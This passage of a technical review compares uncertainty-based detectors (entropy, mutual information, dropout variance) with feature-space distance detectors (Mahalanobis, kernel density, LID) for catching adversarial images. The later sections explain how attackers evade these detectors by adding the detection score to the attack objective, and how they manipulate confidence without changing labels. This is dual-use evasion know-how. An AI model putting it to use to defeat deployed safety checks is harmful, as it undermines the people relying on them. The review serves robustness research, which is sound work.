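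As predictions become more confident, the maximum possible disagreement between models shrinks faster than the simple limit implies. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) worked out which combinations of expected entropy and mutual information a finite set of models can produce. They proved that with two classes, disagreement for a given total entropy is greatest when all models but at most one are completely certain. Suppose four of five models give a class a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0.99. Their average prediction has an entropy of 0.014, and no five models with that total entropy can have a mutual information above 0.003. With 20 models, the maximum is 0.006.

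In experiments with ensembles of image classifiers, mutual information made up only about 20% of total entropy in the largest networks, which had about 41 million parameters. Its share was higher in smaller networks. The larger networks were still better at recognising classes left out of training, so mutual information can rank inputs well even when it is a small share of the total. Adding members to the ensemble improved recognition of those classes and increased mutual information's share.

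Another way to see the effect is to hold the disagreement between logits fixed. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) show in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* that with two classes and small differences between models

I ≈ ½ · p̄(1 − p̄) · σ²

where p̄ is now the average probability of one class and σ² is the variance of the models' margins. The factor p̄(1 − p̄) is 0.25 at the decision boundary and 0.0066 at a margin of 5, so the same scatter gives about 38 times less mutual information there. A multi-step attack that pushes every model far past the boundary suppresses the disagreement signal along with the entropy.

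Smith and Gal showed that, for any number of classes, the leading term of mutual information is proportional to the variance of the predicted probabilities. Feinman and colleagues had used this variance to detect attacks in 2017. The two scores are nearly interchangeable in practice. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compared their rankings of test samples using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, and found values between 0.85 and 0.98.

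### Where entropy does better

Schweighofer and colleagues attacked one network in each ensemble of ten. The entropy of the average prediction detected FGSM attacks better than mutual information or any other epistemic measure they tried, but the epistemic measures were best at detecting PGD attacks.

The three-case table suggests why. A single FGSM step probably makes several networks' individual predictions uncertain, and mutual information subtracts that uncertainty as if it came from ambiguity in the image. Under PGD, the attacked network confidently predicts a wrong class while others still predict the right one, and mutual information measures that disagreement. An attack on all ten networks could remove the disagreement by making them all confidently predict the same wrong class.

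The speech experiments by Däubener and colleagues also favoured entropy, except with a deep ensemble, where the two scores were close.

Results are also mixed for unfamiliar images that haven't been attacked. Schweighofer and colleagues compared 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and an epistemic measure was best on only one. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), mutual information was the more informative score for telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 ones, but this result came from a single training run. If disagreement doesn't reliably reveal unfamiliar photographs, there is less reason to expect models to disagree about attacked images because those images are unfamiliar.

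Bernardino and Aparicio found that entropy was much better than mutual information at catching ordinary mistakes. They simulated two-class ensembles in which each model's logit was the sum of a correct signal, noise shared by all the models and noise of its own. In 40% of cases the models' own noise could be larger, to represent unfamiliar inputs. A reviewer then inspected the 10% of cases with the highest scores. In all 40 settings, ranking by entropy caught more of the ensemble's errors than ranking by mutual information, by 13 to 65 percentage points.

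Disagreement fell further behind entropy as models were added. With the noisiest unfamiliar inputs, the gap grew from 13 points with 3 models to 57 with 50. With more models, their individual noise averages out, and the remaining errors come from the shared noise, which moves every model across the boundary together. In the main simulation, shared noise alone would make the ensemble wrong about 2.3% of the time, which was also the lowest error rate observed. The models disagree little on these errors, but many of the errors lie near the boundary, where entropy is high.

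The simulation contains no attacks. PGD can produce errors far from the boundary, which are very rare in the simulation, so the figures don't apply to adversarial inputs. They do show that the subtraction can discard useful information, since mutual information is only one of the two parts of entropy.

### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) challenges the split into expected entropy and mutual information, which recent work such as the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still treats as standard. Its simplest example is a learner that knows nothing about a two-class input and considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. Epistemic uncertainty should then be at its maximum, but mutual information is only 0.19 nats, out of a possible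 0.69, and expected entropy is 0.50. Mutual information reaches its maximum when the learner is sure that the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, even though that learner knows a good deal more.

They concluded that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. They also objected that expected entropy isn't a reliable estimate of the ambiguity in the data, because each poorly trained model also makes uncertain predictions. Their experiments support this. On CIFAR-10, expected entropy, the supposedly irreducible part of the uncertainty, fell as they added training data. When they shrank the images to about 3 by 3 pixels, the ensembles' accuracy collapsed but mutual information stayed low and almost constant.

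Wimmer and colleagues also object that mutual information increases when a range of equally likely probabilities moves from 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.85, even though its width stays the same. This objection matters less in practice. They report a doubling, but the formula gives a rise from only 0.027 to 0.030 nats.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts label-wise alternatives to mutual information, including the variance of each class's probability. Using this variance removes the dependence on location, but it doesn't fix the main problem, that conflict scores higher than ignorance. The variance is 1/4 for a learner whose distribution is split evenly between probabilities of 0 and 1, three times the 1/12 for a learner whose distribution is uniform over all probabilities. The same paper cites a finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing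 epistemic estimates become almost random when the data is substantially ambiguous, which would undercut the main reason for preferring them to entropy.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Suppose all the training data comes from one region, and the labels in a second region depend on a coin flip that the training data never reveals. The mutual information about a label in the second region stays at log 2 however much data is added from the first, but a single example from the second region reduces it to zero. Whether more data reduces the uncertainty therefore depends on where that data comes from.

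Young's results on ensembles matter more for detection. In one kind of training, every member converges to the same best prediction, so disagreement falls to zero even though the true epistemic uncertainty doesn't. In another, where networks fit a fixed dataset exactly, disagreement on new inputs comes from the random starting weights, and its size depends on a training setting. Experiments confirmed both results. In the first case, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty shrank about a thousandfold while the true value stayed flat. Low disagreement about an attacked image may therefore only mean that the networks were trained alike.

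*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges these drawbacks but keeps mutual information, citing its wide use and practical success. That is reasonable for a detector, which needs models to disagree more on attacked inputs than on clean ones, whatever the disagreement is called. But the defender has to show that they do for each attack and each ensemble, and can't infer it from the claim that mutual information measures what a model doesn't know.

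### Recent tests with dropout and evidential networks

Small tests of dropout give conflicting results on whether attacks raise or lower uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), FGSM and PGD both raised the uncertainty of a landmine classifier, PGD by more, but the comparison covers only a few example images. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) reports the opposite for a classifier that distinguishes real images from generated ones. PGD made it overconfident that images were natural, probably by moving their internal features into the region that natural images occupy.

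Evidential networks are designed to estimate uncertainty without comparing several models. Like the Prior Networks of Malinin and Gales, they output a Dirichlet distribution, whose total α_0 should be small when the network has little evidence. This takes only one forward pass, but the network has to learn to output a small α_0 on inputs unlike its training data. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) tested one with FGSM on CIFAR-100. As the attack got stronger, accuracy fell while the network's estimate of missing evidence stayed low, unless training had included a penalty for evidence in favour of wrong classes.

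*AEGIS*, a detector by Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), did much better, with an AUROC of 0.921 on small ImageNet pictures. Its evidential part classifies five measurements, including entropy, of how the prediction and internal features change when the image is flipped, blurred or otherwise altered, rather than the image itself. The system was also trained to recognise the same five families of attack used in the test, so the score is weak evidence that evidential uncertainty would detect an unknown attack.

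In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckveldt (2026) found that several established forms of adversarial training make networks harder to fool but worse at assigning high uncertainty to the mistakes they still make. They then combined adversarial training with evidential networks. In their method, an attacker uses PGD to change the Dirichlet parameters as much as possible, and the network learns to keep them stable. If no log α_k moves by more than 0.1, for example, α_0 changes by at most 11% and each class probability by at most 22%.

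On CIFAR-10, this gave a better combination of accuracy and uncertainty ranking than earlier methods, averaged over clean images and a strong standard set of attacks. The aim is to reject wrong answers, so an attacked image should pass if the network still classifies it correctly. The network also outputs α_0, a separate measure of ignorance, but rejection is based on the entropy of the average prediction.

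## The case for distance in feature space

An attacker who wants a classifier to label a picture of a cat "dog" only has to change the output. The altered picture can get the same class probabilities as an ordinary photograph of a dog, and several models may even agree on those probabilities. But its features, the numbers that a layer inside the network computes from the image, may still be unlike those of any dog in the training data. Distance detectors check for this mismatch between output and features.

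The last layer of a typical network makes such a mismatch possible. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With ten classes, there are nine independent differences. ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, has 512 features in its last hidden layer, so the features can move any distance in 503 independent directions without changing the probabilities or their entropy.

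### Equal entropy, different distances

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the best-known distance detector. It works on a classifier that is already trained. The defender passes the training images through the network and averages the features f(x) of each class c to get a centre μ_c. The defender then computes a single covariance matrix S for all the classes, which records how features vary around their own centre:

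S = (1/N) Σ_i (f(x_i) − μ(y_i)) (f(x_i) − μ(y_i))ᵀ

where μ(y_i) is the centre of the class that training image i belongs to. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input x to the centre of class c is

d_c² = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

and the detector flags x if even the nearest centre is too far away. Multiplying by S⁻¹ makes a shift count for more in directions where features normally vary little.

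These distances are closely related to softmax. Suppose the features of each class follow a bell curve with covariance S and all classes are equally common. Then the probability of class c is

p_c = exp(−d_c² / 2) / Σ_j exp(−d_j² / 2)

The class probabilities are a softmax with −d_c²/2 as the logit, where d_c is the input's distance from the centre of class c. Adding the same positive amount to every squared distance moves the input further from every class but leaves the probabilities and the entropy unchanged. Entropy depends only on the differences between the squared distances, while the detector uses the distance to the nearest centre.

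For example, suppose a network has two features and its two classes are centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Within each class, the first feature has variance 2, the second has variance 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated.

| Input | Features | d² to left centre | d² to right centre | Margin | Entropy (nats) | Distance to nearest centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, 0.5) | 9 | 1 | 4 | 0.09 | 1 |
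| B | (2, 3) | 44 | 36 | 4 | 0.09 | 6 |
| C | (5, 0) | 24.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 0.0005 | 2.1 |

Inputs A and B have identical class probabilities, so no rule based on entropy can separate them, but B is six times as far from the nearest centre. B and C are both at a straight-line distance of 3 units from the right-hand centre, but B's Mahalanobis distance is nearly three times C's because the second feature rarely lies that far from the centre.

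An attack could also move an image from the left class to exactly (2, 0), where its distance would be zero. Whether distance helps therefore depends on where real attacks put the features.

Lee and colleagues took the link with softmax as a reason to expect bell-shaped classes in trained networks. The link doesn't prove this, because other distributions can produce the same softmax formula. Their better evidence is that assigning each test image to the class with the nearest centre was about as accurate as using softmax.

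### Entropy and distance on the same attacks

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested softmax confidence (the highest class probability) and Mahalanobis distance as detectors on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Each detector had a 5% false positive rate on clean images not used to fit it. Against ordinary PGD attacks, flagging low confidence caught 0% of the attacked images, while Mahalanobis distance caught 98%. The confidence result agrees with Kalita and Singh's results for PGD, and entropy would probably have done no better. The gap was much smaller on unattacked photographs of house numbers, which were unlike the training images. Confidence caught 53% of those and distance caught 70%.

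Entropy did better in Killian, Goodwin and colleagues (2019), in *Kernelized Capsule Networks*. A capsule network groups its units into vectors, called capsules, and a decoder tries to rebuild the input image from them. Killian and colleagues added a Gaussian process, a classifier that bases its predictions on how close the capsules are to 70 learned reference points. They compared the entropy of these predictions with the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the image and the decoder's copy. This is a distance between pixels rather than features, although it also tests whether the features fit the image. They used FGSM, both white-box and transferred from a simpler network, and reported AUROCs on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10:

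| Images | Attack | Reconstruction error | Entropy | Entropy, network without a decoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | White-box | 0.907 | 0.781 | 0.886 |
| MNIST | Black-box | 0.916 | 0.713 | 0.863 |
| SVHN | White-box | 0.927 | 0.795 | 0.569 |
| SVHN | Black-box | 0.923 | 0.813 | 0.676 |
| CIFAR-10 | White-box | 0.892 | 0.706 | 0.758 |
| CIFAR-10 | Black-box | 0.935 | 0.784 | 0.684 |

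Reconstruction error detected attacks better than entropy in all six tests. Killian and colleagues attributed this to the overlap between the entropies of clean and attacked inputs. On MNIST, the entropy threshold for a 5% false positive rate was close to zero because most clean digits had almost no entropy, but a long tail of clean digits still overlapped with the attacked ones. They suggested that entropy might serve as an early warning of a failing model, with reconstruction error as the more dependable sign of a corrupted input.

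Testing with FGSM probably made entropy look more effective than it would against PGD, which tends to produce more confident mistakes. The test may also have overstated how well reconstruction error works. If a decoder can't reproduce the attacker's changes, they add to the error, but harmless noise would do the same. Because the clean group contained only unaltered images, the scores don't measure how many images with harmless noise the detector would flag.

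Some of the advantage of distance detectors comes from refinements that Lee and colleagues added to the basic method. In one test, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had to recognise house numbers as unfamiliar. At a false positive rate of 5%, the highest class probability caught 32% of them, plain Mahalanobis distance caught 55%, and the full method with the refinements caught 96%.

One refinement changes the input slightly before measuring it:

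x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ M(x)), where M(x) = −min_c d_c²

In one refinement, the defender uses an FGSM step to move the image towards its nearest class. Lee and colleagues found that this can separate familiar images further from unfamiliar ones. The other refinement measures distance at several layers and takes a weighted sum of the scores. Either one alone raised the detection rate to more than 90%. These results are for unfamiliar images rather than attacks, but they show that "Mahalanobis distance" can refer to detectors of very different strength.

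An output-based detector can also beat distance if it uses more than one prediction. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, added weak random noise to medical images and measured how much the predicted probability changed. Across three kinds of scan, three networks and four attacks, this method caught 94.8% of attacked images and flagged 3.0% of clean ones. They report that Mahalanobis distance was less accurate and raised more false alarms on every network, but give no figures for it. Their attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, so many attacked images were probably near the decision boundary, where a little noise easily reverses the label. They also left out failed attacks and scans that the network had misclassified before any attack.

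### Neighbours, density and dimension

Mahalanobis distance summarises a class by its centre and spread, which can mislead if the class's features form a curved shape or separate clusters. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem by using either the average distance from an input's features to those of the k closest training images or the distance to the k-th closest.

Kernel density uses more of the training set and gives nearby images the most weight. If ŷ is the predicted class and N_ŷ the number of training images in it, the density at x is

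KD(x) = (1 / N_ŷ) Σ_{i: y_i = ŷ} exp(−‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖² / h²)

where h sets how quickly the influence of a training image fades with distance. A low density means that the input resembles few images of the class the network has assigned it to. Feinman and colleagues, in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), combined this density with the variance of predictions across dropout passes. Density should catch inputs far from the training data, and the variance should catch inputs that lie closer to it but in a region where the network is unsure. A logistic regression, trained on clean, noisy and attacked images, weighs the two scores.

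*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) argues that density misses some attacks. In its example, a normal point and an adversarial point each have 50 neighbours, the same average distance to them (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92). But the neighbours are arranged differently around the two points, and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detects the difference.

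LID measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. In a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the area and therefore, on average, the number of points inside. In a solid, doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies the number by eight. If F(r) is the share of data points within distance r, the local dimension is

LID(r) = r · F′(r) / F(r)

which is 2 for the sheet and 3 for the solid. Ma and colleagues estimated it from the distances r₁ to r_k of the k nearest neighbours:

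LID ≈ −[ (1/k) Σ_i log(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹

Four neighbours at distances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimate of 1.7. Four at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give 5.8, because none are close by and several are at about the same distance. In the illustration with equal densities, the normal point has an LID of 1.53 and the adversarial point has an LID of 4.36.

Ma and colleagues expected attacks to raise LID because natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. An attack can change every pixel independently, so it tends to push an image off the thin surface where natural images lie. Its neighbours then come from the surfaces of several classes and spread out in more directions. In their experiments, attacked images had significantly higher LID than clean images, and the difference grew in deeper layers. Estimates from batches of only 100 images, with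 20 neighbours each, were enough to tell the two groups apart.

### What a distance needs that entropy does not

Unlike entropy, every distance score needs access to the network's internal features and a reference set of training data.

| Score | What the defender computes from training data | Attack examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy | Nothing | None |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | Class centres and a covariance matrix | None |
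| Mahalanobis, several layers | Centres and a covariance matrix for every layer | Usually, to weight the layers |
| Nearest neighbours | Features of many training images | None |
| Density with dropout variance | Features of many training images, by class | Yes, plus noisy images |
| LID | Features of a batch of images at every layer | Yes, plus noisy images |

All of these, including entropy, need a threshold set on clean data, but setting it is riskier for a fitted distance. When Borji gave each class its own covariance matrix and set the threshold on the same images used for fitting, the detector wrongly flagged 77% of new clean images. A covariance matrix with many entries adapts to the images it is fitted to, so their measured distance from the centre is smaller than that of new clean images.

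There is also no single best layer to use. Ma and colleagues saw the largest differences in LID in deep layers, whereas Lee and colleagues often got better results from earlier ones, including for DeepFool. To handle this, Lee and colleagues trained a logistic regression to weight the layers, which pushes the weight of an unhelpful layer towards zero.

Aldahdooh and colleagues call a detector supervised if it is trained on attack examples and unsupervised if it learns from normal data only. A supervised detector may learn to recognise only the attack it was trained on. Lee and colleagues tested this by tuning their detector on FGSM alone, and found that it could still detect BIM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks. At a 5% false positive rate on CIFAR-10, their method caught 95.8% of Carlini–Wagner attacks on a ResNet, compared with 82.9% for LID.

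All four of those attacks work directly on the target network. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) reported in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* that LID was ineffective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against attacks transferred from another network, which is a serious gap.

### Uneven results across attacks and networks

Later tests of Mahalanobis distance are less impressive than the original ones. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, used it as a baseline for their own detector on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. These are some of its accuracies at sorting images into clean and attacked, where guessing would score about 50%:

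| Attack | Accuracy of Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- |
| PGD | 91.3% |
| Square | 89.2% |
| Visible patch | 86.4% |
| FGSM | 73.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 73.6% |
| Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size | 68.3% |
| Universal perturbation, one change reused on many images | 66.4% |
| Changes to a few pixels | 51.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 49.8% |

The drop from PGD to Auto-PGD is striking because both follow the gradient of the same classifier. The result for Carlini–Wagner is also far below the 95.8% detection rate that Lee and colleagues reported. Differences in layers and tuning could explain this gap, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method well.

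Distance did even worse on a vision transformer, a network that relates patches of an image to one another instead of scanning it with local filters. Kaul and colleagues measured the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are real and the share of attacks caught. For PGD, it fell from 0.91 on the ResNet to 0.65 on the transformer. The transformer's scores on all six attacks were between 0.65 and 0.67. A detector that flags every image scores 0.67 when half of them are attacked, so distance may have given almost no information.

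Kaul and colleagues' proposed detector was more than 95% accurate on all the attacks except blur. Like Mahalanobis distance, it measures geometry, but it compares an image's neighbours in feature space with its neighbours after a secret rounding of the pixel values. They did not test entropy or softmax confidence, so the study can't show whether either would have done better on the attacks that Mahalanobis distance missed.

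### When distances overlap

Entropies of clean and attacked inputs overlap partly because some clean inputs are ambiguous, while distances can overlap because an attack may move an image's features fully into the wrong class's region. Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020) showed this on MNIST in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*. They trained a network to place each digit's output near a fixed centre, then used PGD with a limit of 0.3 to move other digits towards that centre. On a two-dimensional map of the outputs, the attacked images formed their own clusters that overlapped the clean ones, so no threshold on the distance to the centre could separate them.

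That attack minimised the distance, so some overlap was expected. But Joe and colleagues found similar overlaps in an ordinary classifier and in networks protected by existing detectors, including one based on LID. They examined the network's final output, which has only ten numbers, one for each digit. An image that copies a class's output can hardly look unusual there, so earlier layers might separate the groups better. Their evidence consists of t-SNE plots, which keep neighbouring points together but can distort larger distances, so the plots don't measure the overlap. As a remedy, Joe and colleagues retrained the network with a separate cluster for attacked images.

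Harmless changes can also increase the distance. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, looked for attacked images among AI-generated faces. They measured the Mahalanobis distance in the last hidden layer of two networks that tell real faces from fake ones, taking the smaller of the distances to the "real" and "fake" centres. For comparison, they used real faces saved again as JPEG files, the compressed format of most photographs online. These are the AUROCs:

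| Attacked images compared with | SigLIP+DINOv2 network | ForAda network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All other images | 0.515 | 0.427 |
| Strongly compressed real faces | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| Lightly compressed real faces | 0.182 | 0.072 |

Scores near zero mean that the compressed photographs were almost always further from the class centres than the attacked images. A distance alarm would therefore mostly have flagged compressed photographs rather than attacked images. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 2/255, which may have disturbed the features less than compression did.

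Kim and colleagues then measured distance at five depths of the DINOv2 part of the first network and combined the results with logistic regression, as Lee and colleagues had done. In a pilot with 100 images per category, the combination separated attacked images from real, fake and compressed ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Compression affected the layers differently. Two of the five did worse than chance at distinguishing attacked images from compressed ones, and two others distinguished them perfectly.

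The same detector failed on the full competition set of 24,404 images. It caught none of the researchers' own 1,002 attacked images, even though its cross-validated AUROC was still 1.000. After they refitted the class statistics on the larger collection, the average distance was 6.75 times the pilot average, so the old decision rule was no longer valid. They tried five repairs, but the detector still caught at most 4.4% of the attacked images.

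They blamed a broader covariance in the larger collection. On its own, though, a broader covariance makes Mahalanobis distances smaller, because the formula divides by the variance. The pilot's small size may be a better explanation. A hundred images per category are too few to estimate a covariance matrix for about a thousand features without heavy smoothing, and the smoothing changes the scale of the distances.

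### Images changed beyond recognition

Borji's main experiment reverses the usual attack. Instead of changing an image slightly to get a wrong label, the attacker changes it drastically while the network keeps the right one. The altered image x′ must satisfy

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε and predicted label of x′ = y

where the distance is now Euclidean and ε is a minimum change rather than a maximum. These are not adversarial inputs in the ordinary sense, because the change is large and the classifier's label is still the original one. They test whether a detector notices that an image no longer looks like anything in the training data.

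The attacker starts from an image that the ResNet-18 labels correctly and repeatedly lowers the loss for the correct class, moving the image away from the original whenever it gets too close. At the largest change on CIFAR-10, the network still labelled every image correctly with a confidence of about 1. Five volunteers recognised 85% of the clean images but only 8% of the altered ones. Five people is a very small sample, but the accuracy of a second network not used in the attack also fell, to 48.5%.

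Softmax confidence and an energy score computed from the logits both caught 0% of these images at a false positive rate of 5%. Mahalanobis distance caught 100%, even at the smallest change tested. Confidence was almost guaranteed to fail because the attack minimises −log p_y. As that loss approaches zero, the probability of the correct class approaches 1 and entropy approaches zero.

Distance was less reliable outside this setting. It again caught nearly all the altered images on a ResNet-152 with ImageNet photographs, but only 43–50% on a small vision transformer. A nearest-neighbour detector on the ResNet-18 never flagged the altered images. It compared the direction of feature vectors and ignored their length, so it may have missed images whose feature vectors had a typical direction but were unusually long.

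Borji then added the detector to the attacker's objective:

minimise −log p_y + λ · d(x′)

where d is the Mahalanobis distance and λ sets how much the attacker cares about it. The total change to each image stayed at about 12 units of Euclidean distance:

| λ | Images that kept their label | Flagged by Mahalanobis distance | Flagged by low confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
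| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 9% |

A very small penalty cut the detection rate from 100% to zero with no drawback for the attacker. The attack also evaded a second Mahalanobis detector fitted to different images, so the attacker didn't need the detector's exact centres and covariance, though the attack still used the classifier's gradients. Measuring distance at two layers didn't help once the attacker accounted for both.

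This attacker had unusual freedom. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and the network reduces them to 512 features, so many large changes to the image leave the features near a class centre. An ordinary attacker has a harder problem, because they have to move the features from one class to another while staying within a small ε of the original image.

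## What happens when the attacker knows the signal

Borji made a Mahalanobis distance detector useless by adding only a small penalty on that distance to the attack objective. Researchers disagree about whether any detection score can do much better. If none can, entropy, disagreement and distance scores only catch attackers who don't know a detector is running or don't bother to evade it.

### Adding the score to the objective

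PGD and similar attacks search for an image that makes some quantity as small or as large as possible, and the attacker chooses the quantity. If the detector's score s is differentiable, the attacker can include it:

minimise ℓ(x′) + λ · s(x′), with x′ within ε of x

Here ℓ is small when the classifier gives the wrong label, and λ sets the weight on evasion. An attacker can put entropy, mutual information or Mahalanobis distance into this formula because each is a differentiable function of the network's outputs or features.

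An alarm for high entropy is easy to evade, because pushing an image further past the decision boundary lowers its entropy. Suppose a two-class alarm goes off above 0.37 nats, which is the entropy at a margin of 2. If the clean margin is 4, the attacker has to lower it by more than 6 instead of more than 4, which takes 50% more ε in a linear classifier. The alarm therefore still protects images that an attacker could only just push over the boundary. A fair test measures how much more the attacker has to change an image, as well as whether the attack succeeds.

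### Ten detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner used MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know there is a detector, the second knows everything about it, and the third knows how the defender built it but not its trained parameters.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed, even against an attacker who knew nothing about them. One of the six was a small network that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input. It caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM but only 81% of Carlini–Wagner attacks, and it flagged 28% of clean images as attacks.

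The attacker with full knowledge evaded all ten. Carlini and Wagner measured the average Euclidean change that a successful attack needed:

| Detector | Images | Change without the detector | Change with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Detection network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
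| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Variance across dropout passes | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Variance across dropout passes | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Kernel density made attacks on digits much harder, but it failed on CIFAR-10 even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. There, 80% of the attacked images had a higher density than the originals.

Feinman and colleagues' dropout-variance detector was the hardest to evade. It caught 75% of ordinary Carlini–Wagner attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade it by combining the classifier and the detector in a single objective, but it still caught 60% of the attacks. They traced this to a flaw in their objective, which gave the search poor gradients. They then searched for images that fooled many random versions of the network at once, since the variance is low when every version gives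 the same wrong label, and succeeded 98% of the time.

If testing had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked fairly robust. When a detector's inventors report that an adaptive attack failed, it may have failed because its objective was bad.

Carlini and Wagner still called this detector the only one of the ten they tested that was "not completely broken". On CIFAR-10, it made the attacker change an image about five times as much, because the attack had to fool random versions of the network without knowing which ones the defender would use. That is nearly as hard as transferring an attack to an unseen network. But the larger change was still invisible in CIFAR-10 images and only close to visible in images of digits.

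Keeping the network's weights secret added little protection. On MNIST, 90% of the attacks also worked on a second network trained on different data, and 98% did when the attacker made the changes 15% larger.

None of the ten detectors used the entropy of a single prediction. The closest measure was dropout variance, which ranks inputs much as mutual information does. Carlini and Wagner remark that an adversary can easily control a network's reported confidence, which suggests they expected plain entropy to do worse. Direct evidence on entropy-based defences is more limited. For example, the attacks that got past TRIM's entropy band were not designed to evade its second test. Malinin and Gales's specially trained Prior Networks, however, resisted an adaptive attack better than other models did.

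### Attacks that leave the label alone

An attacker can also corrupt the uncertainty estimate without changing any predicted labels. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) did this to ImageNet classifiers in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. Their attack lowers the top class's probability when the prediction is correct and raises it when the prediction is wrong, while keeping the same class on top.

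Suppose a two-class network makes one correct prediction with a logit gap of 4 and one wrong prediction with a gap of 0.5. Their entropies are 0.09 and 0.66 nats, so a reviewer who checks only the more uncertain prediction finds the mistake. If an attacker swaps the two gaps, the predicted labels don't change, but the reviewer now checks the correct prediction and accepts the wrong one.

The attack left the networks' accuracy unchanged but made them more confident in their wrong predictions than in their correct ones. Very small perturbations were enough to severely damage the confidence estimates. The attack worked on ordinary softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout and SelectiveNet, a network designed to decline inputs it is unsure about. It also worked on deep ensembles, so averaging several models did not prevent it.

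By the usual definition, these altered images are not adversarial, because the attack causes no new mistakes. A test set containing only images whose predicted label the attack changed would leave them out. The attack needs the correct labels to decide which way to push each image. This restricts an attacker who intercepts other people's data, but someone who alters their own photograph usually knows what it shows.

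In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) manipulated entropy without using the correct labels. They trained a small Bayesian network on handwritten digits and tested it on digits and on notMNIST, which contains images of the letters A to J. Before the attack, entropy was mostly low for digits and higher for letters, as it should be, because the network had never seen letters.

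The researchers then raised the entropy of the digits by steering the average prediction towards equal probabilities for all ten classes, and lowered the entropy of the letters. With changes to each image limited to a Euclidean distance of 0.5, the attack on digits made entropy almost useless for recognising unfamiliar images, and the attack on letters nearly merged the two distributions.

Raising entropy was easier than lowering it. One likely reason is that an attacker can raise the entropy of an averaged prediction by making the individual predictions uncertain or by making them disagree. The attacker can bring it close to zero only by making all the predictions confident and in agreement.

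In a further test, Arce and colleagues mixed equal numbers of digits and letters, kept the images with the lowest entropy and measured the network's accuracy on them. Without an attack, accuracy was high because most of the images they kept were digits. The attack sharply reduced accuracy, whatever share of the images they kept. The network had only two hidden layers of ten units each, so the effect may differ in size in larger networks, but Galil and El-Yaniv's results on ImageNet suggest that they have the same weakness.

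An attacker with less information could sometimes still manipulate uncertainty. In one experiment, a network predicted the quality of wine from chemical measurements, and the attacker tried to increase both the predicted quality and its uncertainty. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker didn't know the network's design or had only a third of the training data. In a simpler regression on artificial data, an attacker with different training data and different prior assumptions failed to increase the uncertainty.

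### Missed attacks and floods of false alarms

Ledda and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. An attacker can lower uncertainty so that a system accepts an input a person should have checked, or raise it to overwhelm the system with inputs to check. In their example, a hospital uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data is sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker could make the model uncertain about every patient and force the hospital to order unnecessary tests.

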